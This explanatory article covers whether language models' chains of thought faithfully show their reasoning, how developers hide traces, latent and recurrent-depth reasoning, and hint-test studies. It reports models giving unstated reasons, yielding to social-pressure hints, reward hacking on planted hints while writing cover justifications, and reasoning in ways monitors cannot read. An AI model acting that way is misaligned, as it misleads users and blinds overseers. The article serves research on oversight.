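# Whether a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, and the case for withholding step-by-step output

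## What a chain of thought is, and four ways to withhold it

A chain of thought (CoT) is text in which a language model works through a problem before giving its answer. For example, a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude may write out a few divisions before stating the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The steps read like a record of how the model reached its answer, so users look them over before believing it, and developers search them for signs that a model is cheating on a task or deceiving someone.

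People disagree about how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. Meanwhile, the field has moved towards showing less of it. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the raw text from their users, and some researchers are building models that do multi-step work without writing out the steps.

### One token at a time

A language model is a large neural network with one basic job: it takes in some text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. *Tyler* (2026), a paper on models that reason without text, sets out this loop in two lines, which simplify to

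$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = [x_t;\, a_t]$$

where $x_t$ is the text so far, $p$ is the network's probability distribution, $a_t$ is the token drawn from it, and the semicolon means "followed by". A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 trips round the loop.

Each trip through the model is one forward pass. The text goes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives (the activations) and passes them to the next, and the last layers produce the probabilities. The number of layers is the same for every question, easy or hard. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this rules out running a search procedure, which chooses each step based on the last one and continues until it reaches its goal. A single pass has no mechanism for stopping at a point that depends on the problem.

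Writing gets around the limit because each token the model produces at the top layer is fed back in at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, likens the written text to working memory. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a later pass can reuse activations from an earlier one, but information can return to a lower layer only as a written token. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text at some point.

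The network processes its own writing like any other input. Alona Fyshe, in Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), notes that if an experimenter edits a chain of thought and restarts the model on the edited version, the model cannot detect the change. This lets researchers change a step and see what happens to the answer.

### From prompts to reasoning models

The term "chain of thought" dates from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which put a few worked examples before a question. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example showed the arithmetic before the answer, 11, where an ordinary example would give only the answer. Large models then wrote out arithmetic for the new question too. This more than doubled the score of the largest models tested on GSM8K, a collection of school-level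 word problems. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" can also set off a chain of thought without any worked examples.

Two of Wei and colleagues' controls help explain why the method works. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens but no steps. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as writing no steps at all. So on those problems the gain came from writing meaningful text before the answer, which is some evidence that the models were using that text.

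Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Developers train these models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, given one attempt per problem, solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

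The training also changed the steps themselves. Korbak and colleagues argue that when an ordinary model writes steps on request, it is under the same pressure to make them look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes. Training rewards a reasoning model for its final result, and improves the steps only insofar as they help produce it. The steps may therefore contain things that training has removed from the answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A reasoning model also keeps its chain of thought separate from its answer, so a developer can show one without the other.

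### One problem, three texts

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for programmers, uses the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 as its example. Euclid's algorithm finds it by dividing the larger number by the smaller, keeping the remainder, and repeating with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over:

$$1071 = 2 \times 462 + 147$$
$$462 = 3 \times 147 + 21$$
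$$147 = 7 \times 21 + 0$$

The last remainder before zero is the answer, 21.

A reasoning model can produce up to three texts on the way to telling a user this. First comes the reasoning trace, the raw chain of thought. Anthropic never releases it, so the following one is invented:

> I need the gcd of 1071 and 462. I could factor them. 462 is 2·3·7·11. 1071 is 3·357, which is 3·3·119, and 119 is 7·17. Or I could use Euclid's algorithm, which is cleaner to show. 1071 less 924 is 147. 462 less 441 is 21. 147 is 7·21, so the gcd is 21. The factors agree, since the shared ones are 3 and 7.

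The reasoning summary comes next and is written by a second model. In Anthropic's example, it names the Euclidean algorithm, lists the three divisions and gives the result. The answer comes last. In the same example, it introduces the Euclidean algorithm and begins to explain it, so the steps appear again in the reply.

If the invented trace were the real one, a reader of the summary would not learn that the model had factored both numbers first. That omission is harmless, but others matter more. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that an overseer needs to judge confidence, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They rank the evidence by its distance from the computation, starting with the activations, which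 are closest, followed by the raw trace, the processed trace and the explanation the user sees.

### What "faithful" means

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote before chains of thought were common and had explanations of any kind in mind. They considered a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn", since any explanation simplifies, and wanted researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses these definitions and also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

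Their example of the gap between plausibility and faithfulness is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but has little to do with how the program arrived at its prediction, the judge is worse off than with no explanation. The judge can't detect the problem by reading more carefully, because anyone who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one that way would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human ratings of reasoning therefore measure plausibility, even when the raters are experts.

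Whether a chain of thought is correct is a separate question from whether it is faithful. A model might have memorized the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a common worked example in introductions to Euclid's algorithm. If it then writes out the three divisions, every line is true, but the divisions played no part in producing the answer. A valid proof written after the model's answer is already fixed is unfaithful for the same reason. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached its conclusion another way. A trace can also be faithful but wrong, as when a model gets 137 instead of 147 in the first subtraction and then divides correctly to reach a greatest common divisor of 1. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in right answers and found 48 of them sound, which is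 evidence of correctness but shows very little about faithfulness.

Completeness is harder to separate from faithfulness. If the user adds "my teacher got 21", the model might do the divisions, get 21 and stop, when without the remark it would have gone on to check. A trace that doesn't mention the teacher is then incomplete but mostly faithful, because the divisions did produce the answer. If the user instead writes "my teacher got 42", the model might produce incorrect divisions that end in 42, again without mentioning the teacher. That trace is unfaithful on any reasonable reading, because the omitted remark decided the answer.

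Researchers say that a model verbalises a factor when its written reasoning mentions that factor. Many experiments on faithfulness mainly check for this. Nwadike and colleagues relay the objection that such tests confuse completeness with causal relevance, because a trace can help produce the answer and still leave out something that mattered. The objection seems right, but it does not make the trace that ends in 42 faithful.

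Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and outputs. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), it requires only that an overseer can detect some property, and the reasoning need not reflect the cause of the decision. For example, a trace that contains the words "Let's hack" is enough to flag a run, even if the rest of the trace poorly reflects the computation.

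A monitor can also misjudge a trace that does reflect how the model reached its answer, at least in principle, so the monitor's mistakes don't show that the trace is unfaithful. Li and colleagues had models look for security holes in code and asked a jury of three other language models to grade the analyses. Although the jury had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, it unanimously accepted an account of a memory overflow that cannot happen in the way the trace described. On one model's analyses, the jury's exact accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.53 for a grader that marks everything correct. Yet suppressing an activation pattern linked to one of that model's stated reasoning steps changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This is a modest sign that what the trace described was connected to the answer. The evidence that the jury failed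 is much stronger than the evidence that the traces were faithful.

### Four ways to withhold reasoning

"Withholding a model's reasoning" can refer to at least four policies, which differ in whether the model produces any reasoning text.

| Practice | Does the model still write reasoning? | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the trace | Yes | The developer. The user gets a summary or nothing |
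| Forbidding steps in the answer | A reasoning model does, in its trace. Other models do not | Whoever has access to the trace |
| Switching reasoning off | No | Nobody, since there is none |
| Latent reasoning | Not for the part it does internally | Nobody directly. Researchers with access to the network can study its activations |

**Hiding the trace** is standard at the big developers. OpenAI says in its current developer guide that it does not expose raw reasoning but offers summaries on request. It still bills for the hidden tokens. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full trace, which the customer's software can send back in the next request but cannot read. On its recent models, even the summary is off by default. Hiding the trace does not reduce accuracy, because the model still writes the same text. An unfaithful trace cannot mislead a user who never sees it, though an unfaithful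 summary can. Leakage, the disclosure through reasoning text of something meant to stay private, becomes less likely but remains possible because the text still exists. The developer, rather than the user, can monitor the trace. OpenAI gave this ability to monitor as one of its reasons for hiding the trace, alongside competitive advantage.

**Forbidding steps in the answer** takes only an instruction, such as "Return only the code in your reply" in one of the sample prompts in OpenAI's guide. The effect depends on the model. A reasoning model can comply and still write thousands of tokens in its trace, so the instruction changes what the user reads but doesn't necessarily affect accuracy or the developer's view of the trace. It also doesn't remove private material from the trace. A model with no separate trace can only work through a problem in its reply, so the same instruction makes it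 answer without writing out any steps first. A study's finding that "answer only" prompts do or don't cause harm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of model it tested.

**Switching reasoning off** means that the model must answer at once, without writing any reasoning. This removes both unfaithful reasoning and leaks through reasoning text, but it leaves a monitor only the model's actions and outputs to read. It also makes the model less accurate on problems that need many dependent steps. Developers' settings only approximate this practice, because they turn off the separate trace, and a model may then put its steps in the reply unless the prompt also forbids them. The option is also disappearing from top models. OpenAI doesn't let customers choose "none" as the effort level for GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 cannot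 run with thinking off, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 can, except at its two highest effort settings. Reasoning can also be missing when nobody has turned it off. The UK AI Security Institute notes in the documentation for its testing software, Inspect, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may write no reasoning tokens on prompts they treat as easy.

**Latent reasoning** is computation that takes place in the network's internal activity instead of in written text. Every forward pass involves some. The practice at issue is building models to do their multi-step work that way. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) sets the two arrangements side by side. An ordinary chain of thought runs from question to reasoning tokens to answer,

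$$x \to (r_1, \dots, r_m) \to a,$$

and the latent version replaces the tokens with vectors, that is, lists of numbers:

$$x \to (z_1, \dots, z_L) \to a.$$

Coconut, the best-known design of this kind, feeds the network's final activations back in as the next input without first turning them into a word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that a vector can in principle hold several candidate next steps at once, whereas choosing a word commits the model to one continuation. Other designs run the same layers repeatedly within a pass, and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) counts these looped networks as latent reasoning too.

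Unlike switching reasoning off, latent reasoning might preserve accuracy on hard problems, since the model still performs the extra steps. It leaves no reasoning text to leak, but no one, including the developer, can read the reasoning, and any steps the model does write may cover only part of the work. This became a practical concern in September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The technique is called "recurrent depth", according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). GPT-6 Astra still writes a trace, and users cannot turn it off. If the report is right, the model combines hidden written reasoning with unwritten reasoning,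 and the length of its trace does not show how much reasoning is unwritten.

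## What theory says a model can compute without writing it down

Every forward pass goes through a fixed stack of layers, so a 60-layer model has 60 rounds in which to build one result on another before it writes its next token. Each round can do a large amount of computation in parallel, and a longer prompt allows more of it, but the number of rounds stays the same.

This limit starts to matter when tracking cards through a list of shuffles. Five cards start in the order A B C D E. Each shuffle is written as five numbers, which give the cards' old positions in their new order. For example, the shuffle 2 3 1 5 4 turns A B C D E into B C A E D.

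| Shuffle | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 5 4 | B C A E D |
| 5 2 4 1 3 | D C E B A |
| 2 1 3 5 4 | C D E A B |

Updating a row one shuffle at a time takes a thousand steps for a thousand shuffles. Merging neighbouring pairs into single shuffles, with all the pairs merged at once, takes only ten rounds: the first leaves 500 shuffles, the second leaves 250, and so on down to one. But a longer list takes more rounds, and the network can run only a fixed number. If every shuffle only rotated the row by some number of places, their order wouldn't matter, and a single sum would give the answer for a list of any length.

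### What written steps add

Theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, whose depth (the longest path from input to output) doesn't grow with the length $n$ of the input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that write no steps inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. Composing shuffles of five cards is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class where depth may grow with the logarithm of $n$, as it does in the merging method. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can compose lists of shuffles of every length in one pass.

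Much of the theory rests on the standard conjecture that these classes differ. Anthropic's proof in November 2026 that two algebraic classes, VP and VNP, are different doesn't help prove it. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the conjecture for one kind of model. If the network rounds every arithmetic result to a fixed number of digits, a pass falls into a weaker class, whose circuits have no majority gates and provably cannot compose the shuffles.

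Writing out steps lifts the limit because each new token starts another pass through the model. The table of cards above is a chain of thought, because each line can be worked out from just the line before it and one shuffle. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the gain depends on the number of written steps for slightly idealised transformers.

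| Written steps, for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Little more. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where it helps |
| About $n$ | Track anything with a fixed number of states, such as the row of cards |
| About $n^2$ | Decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

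The proof by Li and colleagues shows why a short chain adds so little computing power. Ten yes-or-no tokens allow only 1,024 different chains, and a wide enough network could check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token follows from those before it. Checking every chain takes too much computation only when the chains are long.

The proof that long chains help shows how a model can imitate a circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, each recording the output of one gate. For each token, the attention mechanism, which fetches information from earlier positions, retrieves the two values that feed that gate, and the rest of the layer computes the result.

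A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them, so Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose shuffles. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. With a chain, even shallow models solved the task. Li and colleagues trained other models with the running results as extra labels but made them answer without writing those results out. These models did not solve the task well either, so richer training data alone does not explain the chain's advantage.

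### When the text has to carry the work

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask what an already trained model can do once its chain is gone. Suppose an experimenter lets the model write its chain, then replaces it with something unrelated to its content, such as dots or a repeat of the question. Making the replacement takes a fixed number of passes, and answering takes one more. The whole procedure is still a circuit of constant depth, so it can't beat the best accuracy that any such circuit reaches on the task. He and colleagues call this the task's ceiling:

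$$\text{accuracy with the chain erased} \;\le\; \text{ceiling}$$

Any part of the full model's score above the ceiling comes from the content of its chain, however the model is trained. A companion theorem shows that a constant-depth procedure can't write such a chain either, even approximately, so the tokens have to build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the size of the input.

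The text must carry part of the computation when a problem is above the ceiling, but for problems below it, the text may play no part in reaching the answer. A model could already have the sum of a list of rotations and still write them out one at a time, just as a model that has memorized the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 could still write out the divisions.

He and colleagues tested this on the 60 even permutations of five objects, where guessing scores 1/60, or 0.0167. Small transformers with a chain scored 1.000 on lists of up to 128 permutations. When the chain was erased, they scored between 0.0148 and 0.0188. Without a chain, a two-layer model could keep track of about 8 permutations, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110.

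This is about as clean as such experiments get, but it leaves a lot open for large models. The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas a deep enough network can handle any list of fixed length in one pass. He and colleagues describe the ceiling for these permutations as known, but for TC⁰ it depends on the same conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they were equal, the ceiling would be 1. Nobody knows the ceiling for competition mathematics. Researchers have to measure how much a leading model can compute in a single pass.

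A model can also need its chain on a task that one pass could in principle handle. In one of the easier families of permutations, the ceiling is 1, but the models without a chain reached only 0.25 because training never produced the right circuit. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the tests that He and colleagues ran on open Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without their chains, these models scored at most 0.030 on the hard permutations, but they did equally badly on the easy ones. Their failure shows that they relied on the text, but it is little evidence of whether depth limited them.

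### Computation and rationalisation

Reasoning text can therefore be computation, which holds intermediate results that the model goes on to use, or rationalisation, which justifies an answer that the model would have given anyway. One trace can contain both, and they can look alike. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe a geometry problem in which a model twice wrote that it might have made an error. They restarted the model many times from just before and just after each remark. One remark made no difference to the chance of reaching the final answer. The other exposed a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

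Du and colleagues then asked language models to identify, from the text alone, which steps mattered. Capable models beat a simple baseline but scored far below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Special training brought a judge close to that maximum only for traces that ended in wrong answers.

Du and colleagues' method can't establish whether an entire chain is unnecessary. Each restarted run still writes the rest of its chain, so a model that reliably works through a thousand shuffles would look certain of success at the first step even if it depended on every line. With thinking mode on, the share of traces in which success was likely from the first step rose from 24% to 61%, but this doesn't show, as they conclude, that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began.

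Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a more general account. They divide a run into the prompt $P$, the chain of thought $C$ and the answer $A$. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt bears on the answer travels through the chain, $P \to C \to A$. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a direct path, $P \to A$. They set three conditions for a faithful chain:

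- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- Completeness: given the chain, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

Written reasoning is part of a model's computation, rather than a rationalisation, if the model needed it to reach the answer. A valid proof written after the model has settled on its answer can be sufficient and complete, since a reader could predict the answer from it, but it isn't necessary. The only way to test for necessity is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

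The conditions are useful, but a misleading chain can satisfy all three. Suppose a user writes "my teacher got 42" and the model invents divisions that end in 42. The chain determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing once the chain is there, and a different last line would probably have produced a different answer. Yet the divisions came out as they did because of the user's remark about the teacher, which the chain never mentions. The conditions test whether the model reached its answer through the chain, but they are much less informative about whether the chain is honest.

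Measuring the conditions is also hard. Jia and colleagues compared two open models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. A measure of sufficiency ranked the two models correctly, as did measures of the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt and the chain. A measure of necessity that blocked the model's access to its chain ranked them in the wrong order. With only two models, a correct ranking is weak evidence for any of the measures.

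The account is more useful as a guide to training. Jia and colleagues modified reinforcement learning so that only the chain's tokens directly affected the weight updates. They trained one model this way and another in the ordinary way, both on mathematics problems without hints, then gave both wrong hints. The hints swayed the two models about equally often. When a hint swayed the model trained with the modified method, its chain reflected the hint, at least implicitly, around 90% of the time. Under ordinary training, such traces became rarer as training went on.

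### Needing the text and trusting its meaning

Even if an experiment shows that a model can't answer without its chain, the chain may not mean what an English reader takes it to mean. He and colleagues point out that the necessity theorem doesn't require the chain to be faithful or even readable. A model could write each row of cards in a private code, with "Paris" for A and "therefore" for B, and erasing the text would still ruin its accuracy.

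Even when extra text helps a model, the content of that text may not be what helped. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to write filler tokens, rows of dots, in place of reasoning. With the dots, the models solved two algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve when they answered at once. This fits the theory, because dots give each layer more positions to work in, which adds width but no depth. They can therefore help with tasks that split into parallel parts, such as adding up rotations, but can't replace written reasoning for working through a long list of shuffles. Wei and colleagues found that dots didn't help with school word problems, though their models hadn't been trained to use them. An overseer might worry that readable sentences could also serve as filler, while the model computes its answer without writing down the steps.

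Results on traces with wrong content are more troubling. Li and colleagues note that worked examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers even when their steps are incorrect. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes, using traces that imitated the steps of a standard search algorithm. Models trained on traces unrelated to the given maze did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes better.

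These models may have done little of their computation in the trace. A path is itself a long string of tokens, so they may have worked it out while writing the answer. Or the traces may have encoded information about the maze in some form other than their official meaning. In either case, a reader could not rely on the trace to learn how the model found the path. But nobody showed that the models needed a meaningful trace to solve the mazes, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that a model can't solve without writing out its intermediate steps.

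Du and colleagues report that Levy and colleagues (2025) suggest thinking of a chain of thought as "externalized computational state" rather than a message to anyone. The theory fits this view because the model's next pass must be able to use what the model has stored, even if a human reader can't. But models learn to write from human text, so readable English is probably the easiest kind of state for them to use. Du and colleagues also cite work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. That gives some reason to trust traces on hard problems, but it could disappear if developers trained their models differently.

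### Running the layers more than once

Recurrent depth changes how much a model has to write. The model passes its activations through a block of layers and feeds the output back into the same block several times before producing a token, so information returns to a lower layer without being written as text. A model with 10 ordinary layers and a block of 20 that runs four times has a depth of $10 + 4 \times 20 = 90$, although it stores the weights of only 30 layers.

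If the developer fixes the number of repeats, the pass still has constant depth, so He and colleagues' theorems still apply, though the bound is higher. The same is true of a fixed number of latent steps in a design like Coconut. If the number of repeats can grow with the problem, the bound disappears. With the merging method, about ten rounds are enough for a thousand shuffles. About twenty are enough for a million shuffles, which would need a million lines in a written chain that updates the row after each one.

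Extra depth helps less on some other tasks, such as repeated squaring, which Li and colleagues also studied. In this task, the model repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Cryptographers conjecture that no shortcut exists for suitable numbers. If so, a looped network would need roughly one round per squaring, and a model with a modest number of repeats would still have to write out intermediate steps. On many other tasks, extra depth can let a model do internally what it used to compute in text, leaving the text as mere commentary. Readers could not detect this change from the wording, which is why GPT-6 Astra's reported design matters to people who monitor traces.

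## Experiments that change the question

A reader cannot tell from a reasoning trace alone whether it leaves out something that decided the answer. In the hint test, experimenters get around this by adding the deciding factor themselves. If a model answers B to a question, but answers C once the question includes the remark "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", the remark probably caused the change, and anyone can check whether the reasoning mentions the professor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rely on this test, and that researchers have read too much into the results.

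### How the hint test works

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a cue in the prompt that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer moves to the option the cue points to.
4. Count how many of those traces verbalise the cue.
5. Correct for answers that would have moved without the cue.

The third step discards most of the data because hints usually don't change a model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve models and found that hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

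The fifth step is there because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If its second answer lands on the hinted option by chance, a trace that omits the hint is perfectly faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their score, in the form given by Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, amounts to

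$$\text{score} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{v}{m},\; 1\right\}$$

where $m$ is the number of answers that moved to the hinted option, $v$ is the number of those whose reasoning verbalises the hint, and $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, allows for moves that happened by chance.

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with one. In 200 cases the answer moves to the hinted option. In another 40 it moves to one of the two remaining options, about 20 to each, and the hint can't explain those moves. If chance moves are equally likely to land on any option, about 20 of the 200 moves to the hinted option were also chance. The hint caused the other 180, so $\alpha = 180/200 = 0.9$. If 54 of the 200 traces verbalise the hint, the score is $0.27/0.9 = 0.30$. If 190 did, the division would give 1.06, so the score is capped at 1.

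The correction's weakness is its assumption that chance changes of answer spread evenly across the other options. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how this assumption can fail. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions, without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a correct hint, all 16 changes would have looked like the hint's effect. A capable model's chance changes tend to land on the right answer, so a correction that assumes an even spread removes too few of them when the hint is correct. It's unclear how much this problem lowered the scores that Chen and colleagues reported, because they used both correct and incorrect hints and had their models pick the most probable token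 each time, which reduces randomness. Later studies mostly avoid the problem by using only wrong hints.

### Planted hints, 2023 to 2025

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before reasoning models existed. As Young recounts, they added cues to a set of difficult reasoning tasks, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention the cues.

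They also tested whether models rely on social stereotypes, where the cue is part of the question. A typical question describes two people who differ in one respect, such as whether they use a wheelchair, and asks which one knew her material. The text never states the answer. Models sometimes relied on the stereotype but gave other reasons for their answers.

Luo and colleagues reproduce a clear example of this from Matton and colleagues (2025). GPT-3.5 had to choose a nurse from two candidates, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and picked the woman 74% of the time. When the experimenters swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender.

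Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models. They used six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, a previous answer attributed to the model, a visual pattern marking one option, metadata containing the answer, grading code that revealed it, and a message about unauthorised access to the answer. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. For the more worrying hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

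Anthropic's researchers then studied reward hacking, or collecting the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. During training, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, the model gets a medical question about what raises the risk of cancer, with a hint that the answer is fish. It writes a long justification for fish and never mentions the hint.

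The training rewarded only the final choice, and a model can copy a letter from a hint without writing any steps, so nothing in the training favoured mentioning the hint. I expect a model would be more likely to mention a hack that takes planning. Still, a developer could accidentally train a model to use hints without mentioning them, and an overseer who read the traces would see what looked like ordinary medical reasoning.

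Chen and colleagues also tried to raise the scores. They trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also report more of what influenced it. The score at first rose by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another, but then levelled off at scores of 28% and 20% despite more training of the same kind.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

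The experiments so far put the answer in the question, which users rarely do. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used questions without planted answers. They asked models comparison questions, such as whether one film came out before another, and then asked again with the two films swapped. Exactly one of the two answers should be Yes. A model that has a date wrong will still give opposite answers if it reasons consistently. If it keeps answering Yes to both, something about the wording is affecting its answers, and the reasoning doesn't mention it.

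The test used 4,834 pairs of questions and 15 leading models, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favour Yes or No across all questions of that type, and the favoured answer had to be wrong on the version where the model did worse.

One pair of questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model answered No in 198 of 200 runs. In one run, it reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it answered No in 126 of 200 runs. This time it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

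GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The share was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. Claude's 0.04% is compatible with its 25% on the hint test because the hint test counts only answers that a cue has already changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs and use a strict standard for calling one unfaithful. Claude had slightly more unfaithful pairs when its thinking limit rose from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, because it made up reasons for a Yes or a No on some questions it had previously declined to answer.

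Changing the wording might instead change which facts the model recalls, and the written reasoning might then accurately show how the model got from the wrong facts to its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not ruled this out, though they did find signs of the bias in the network's activations before the reasoning began. Faulty recall plausibly explains why a model gives two release dates for the same film, but it is a poor explanation for the river and the salt flat, because the model placed them correctly both times and changed its standard for "south".

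The same paper describes a different failure on hard math problems. A model would reach a correct answer through a plainly illogical step, present the result as proved, and classify the step as illogical when asked about it in a separate run.

### The 2026 replications

Two reasoning models are a small sample, and both are now old. Young ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Excluding the visual hint, which rarely worked, hints changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

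The type of hint made a large difference. Young scored the traces once with Claude Sonnet 4 and once with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models.

| Hint | What the prompt contained | Verbalised, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Verbalised, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
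| Sycophancy | The opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags containing an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | A note on the answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

According to Sonnet's scores, models were most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules and least likely to mention social pressure. This is mildly reassuring if the concern is cheating, but less so if it is flattery.

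Using a keyword search, Young also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but it could equally be that a short answer leaves out most of what was in the trace. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint, even when the trace mentions it.

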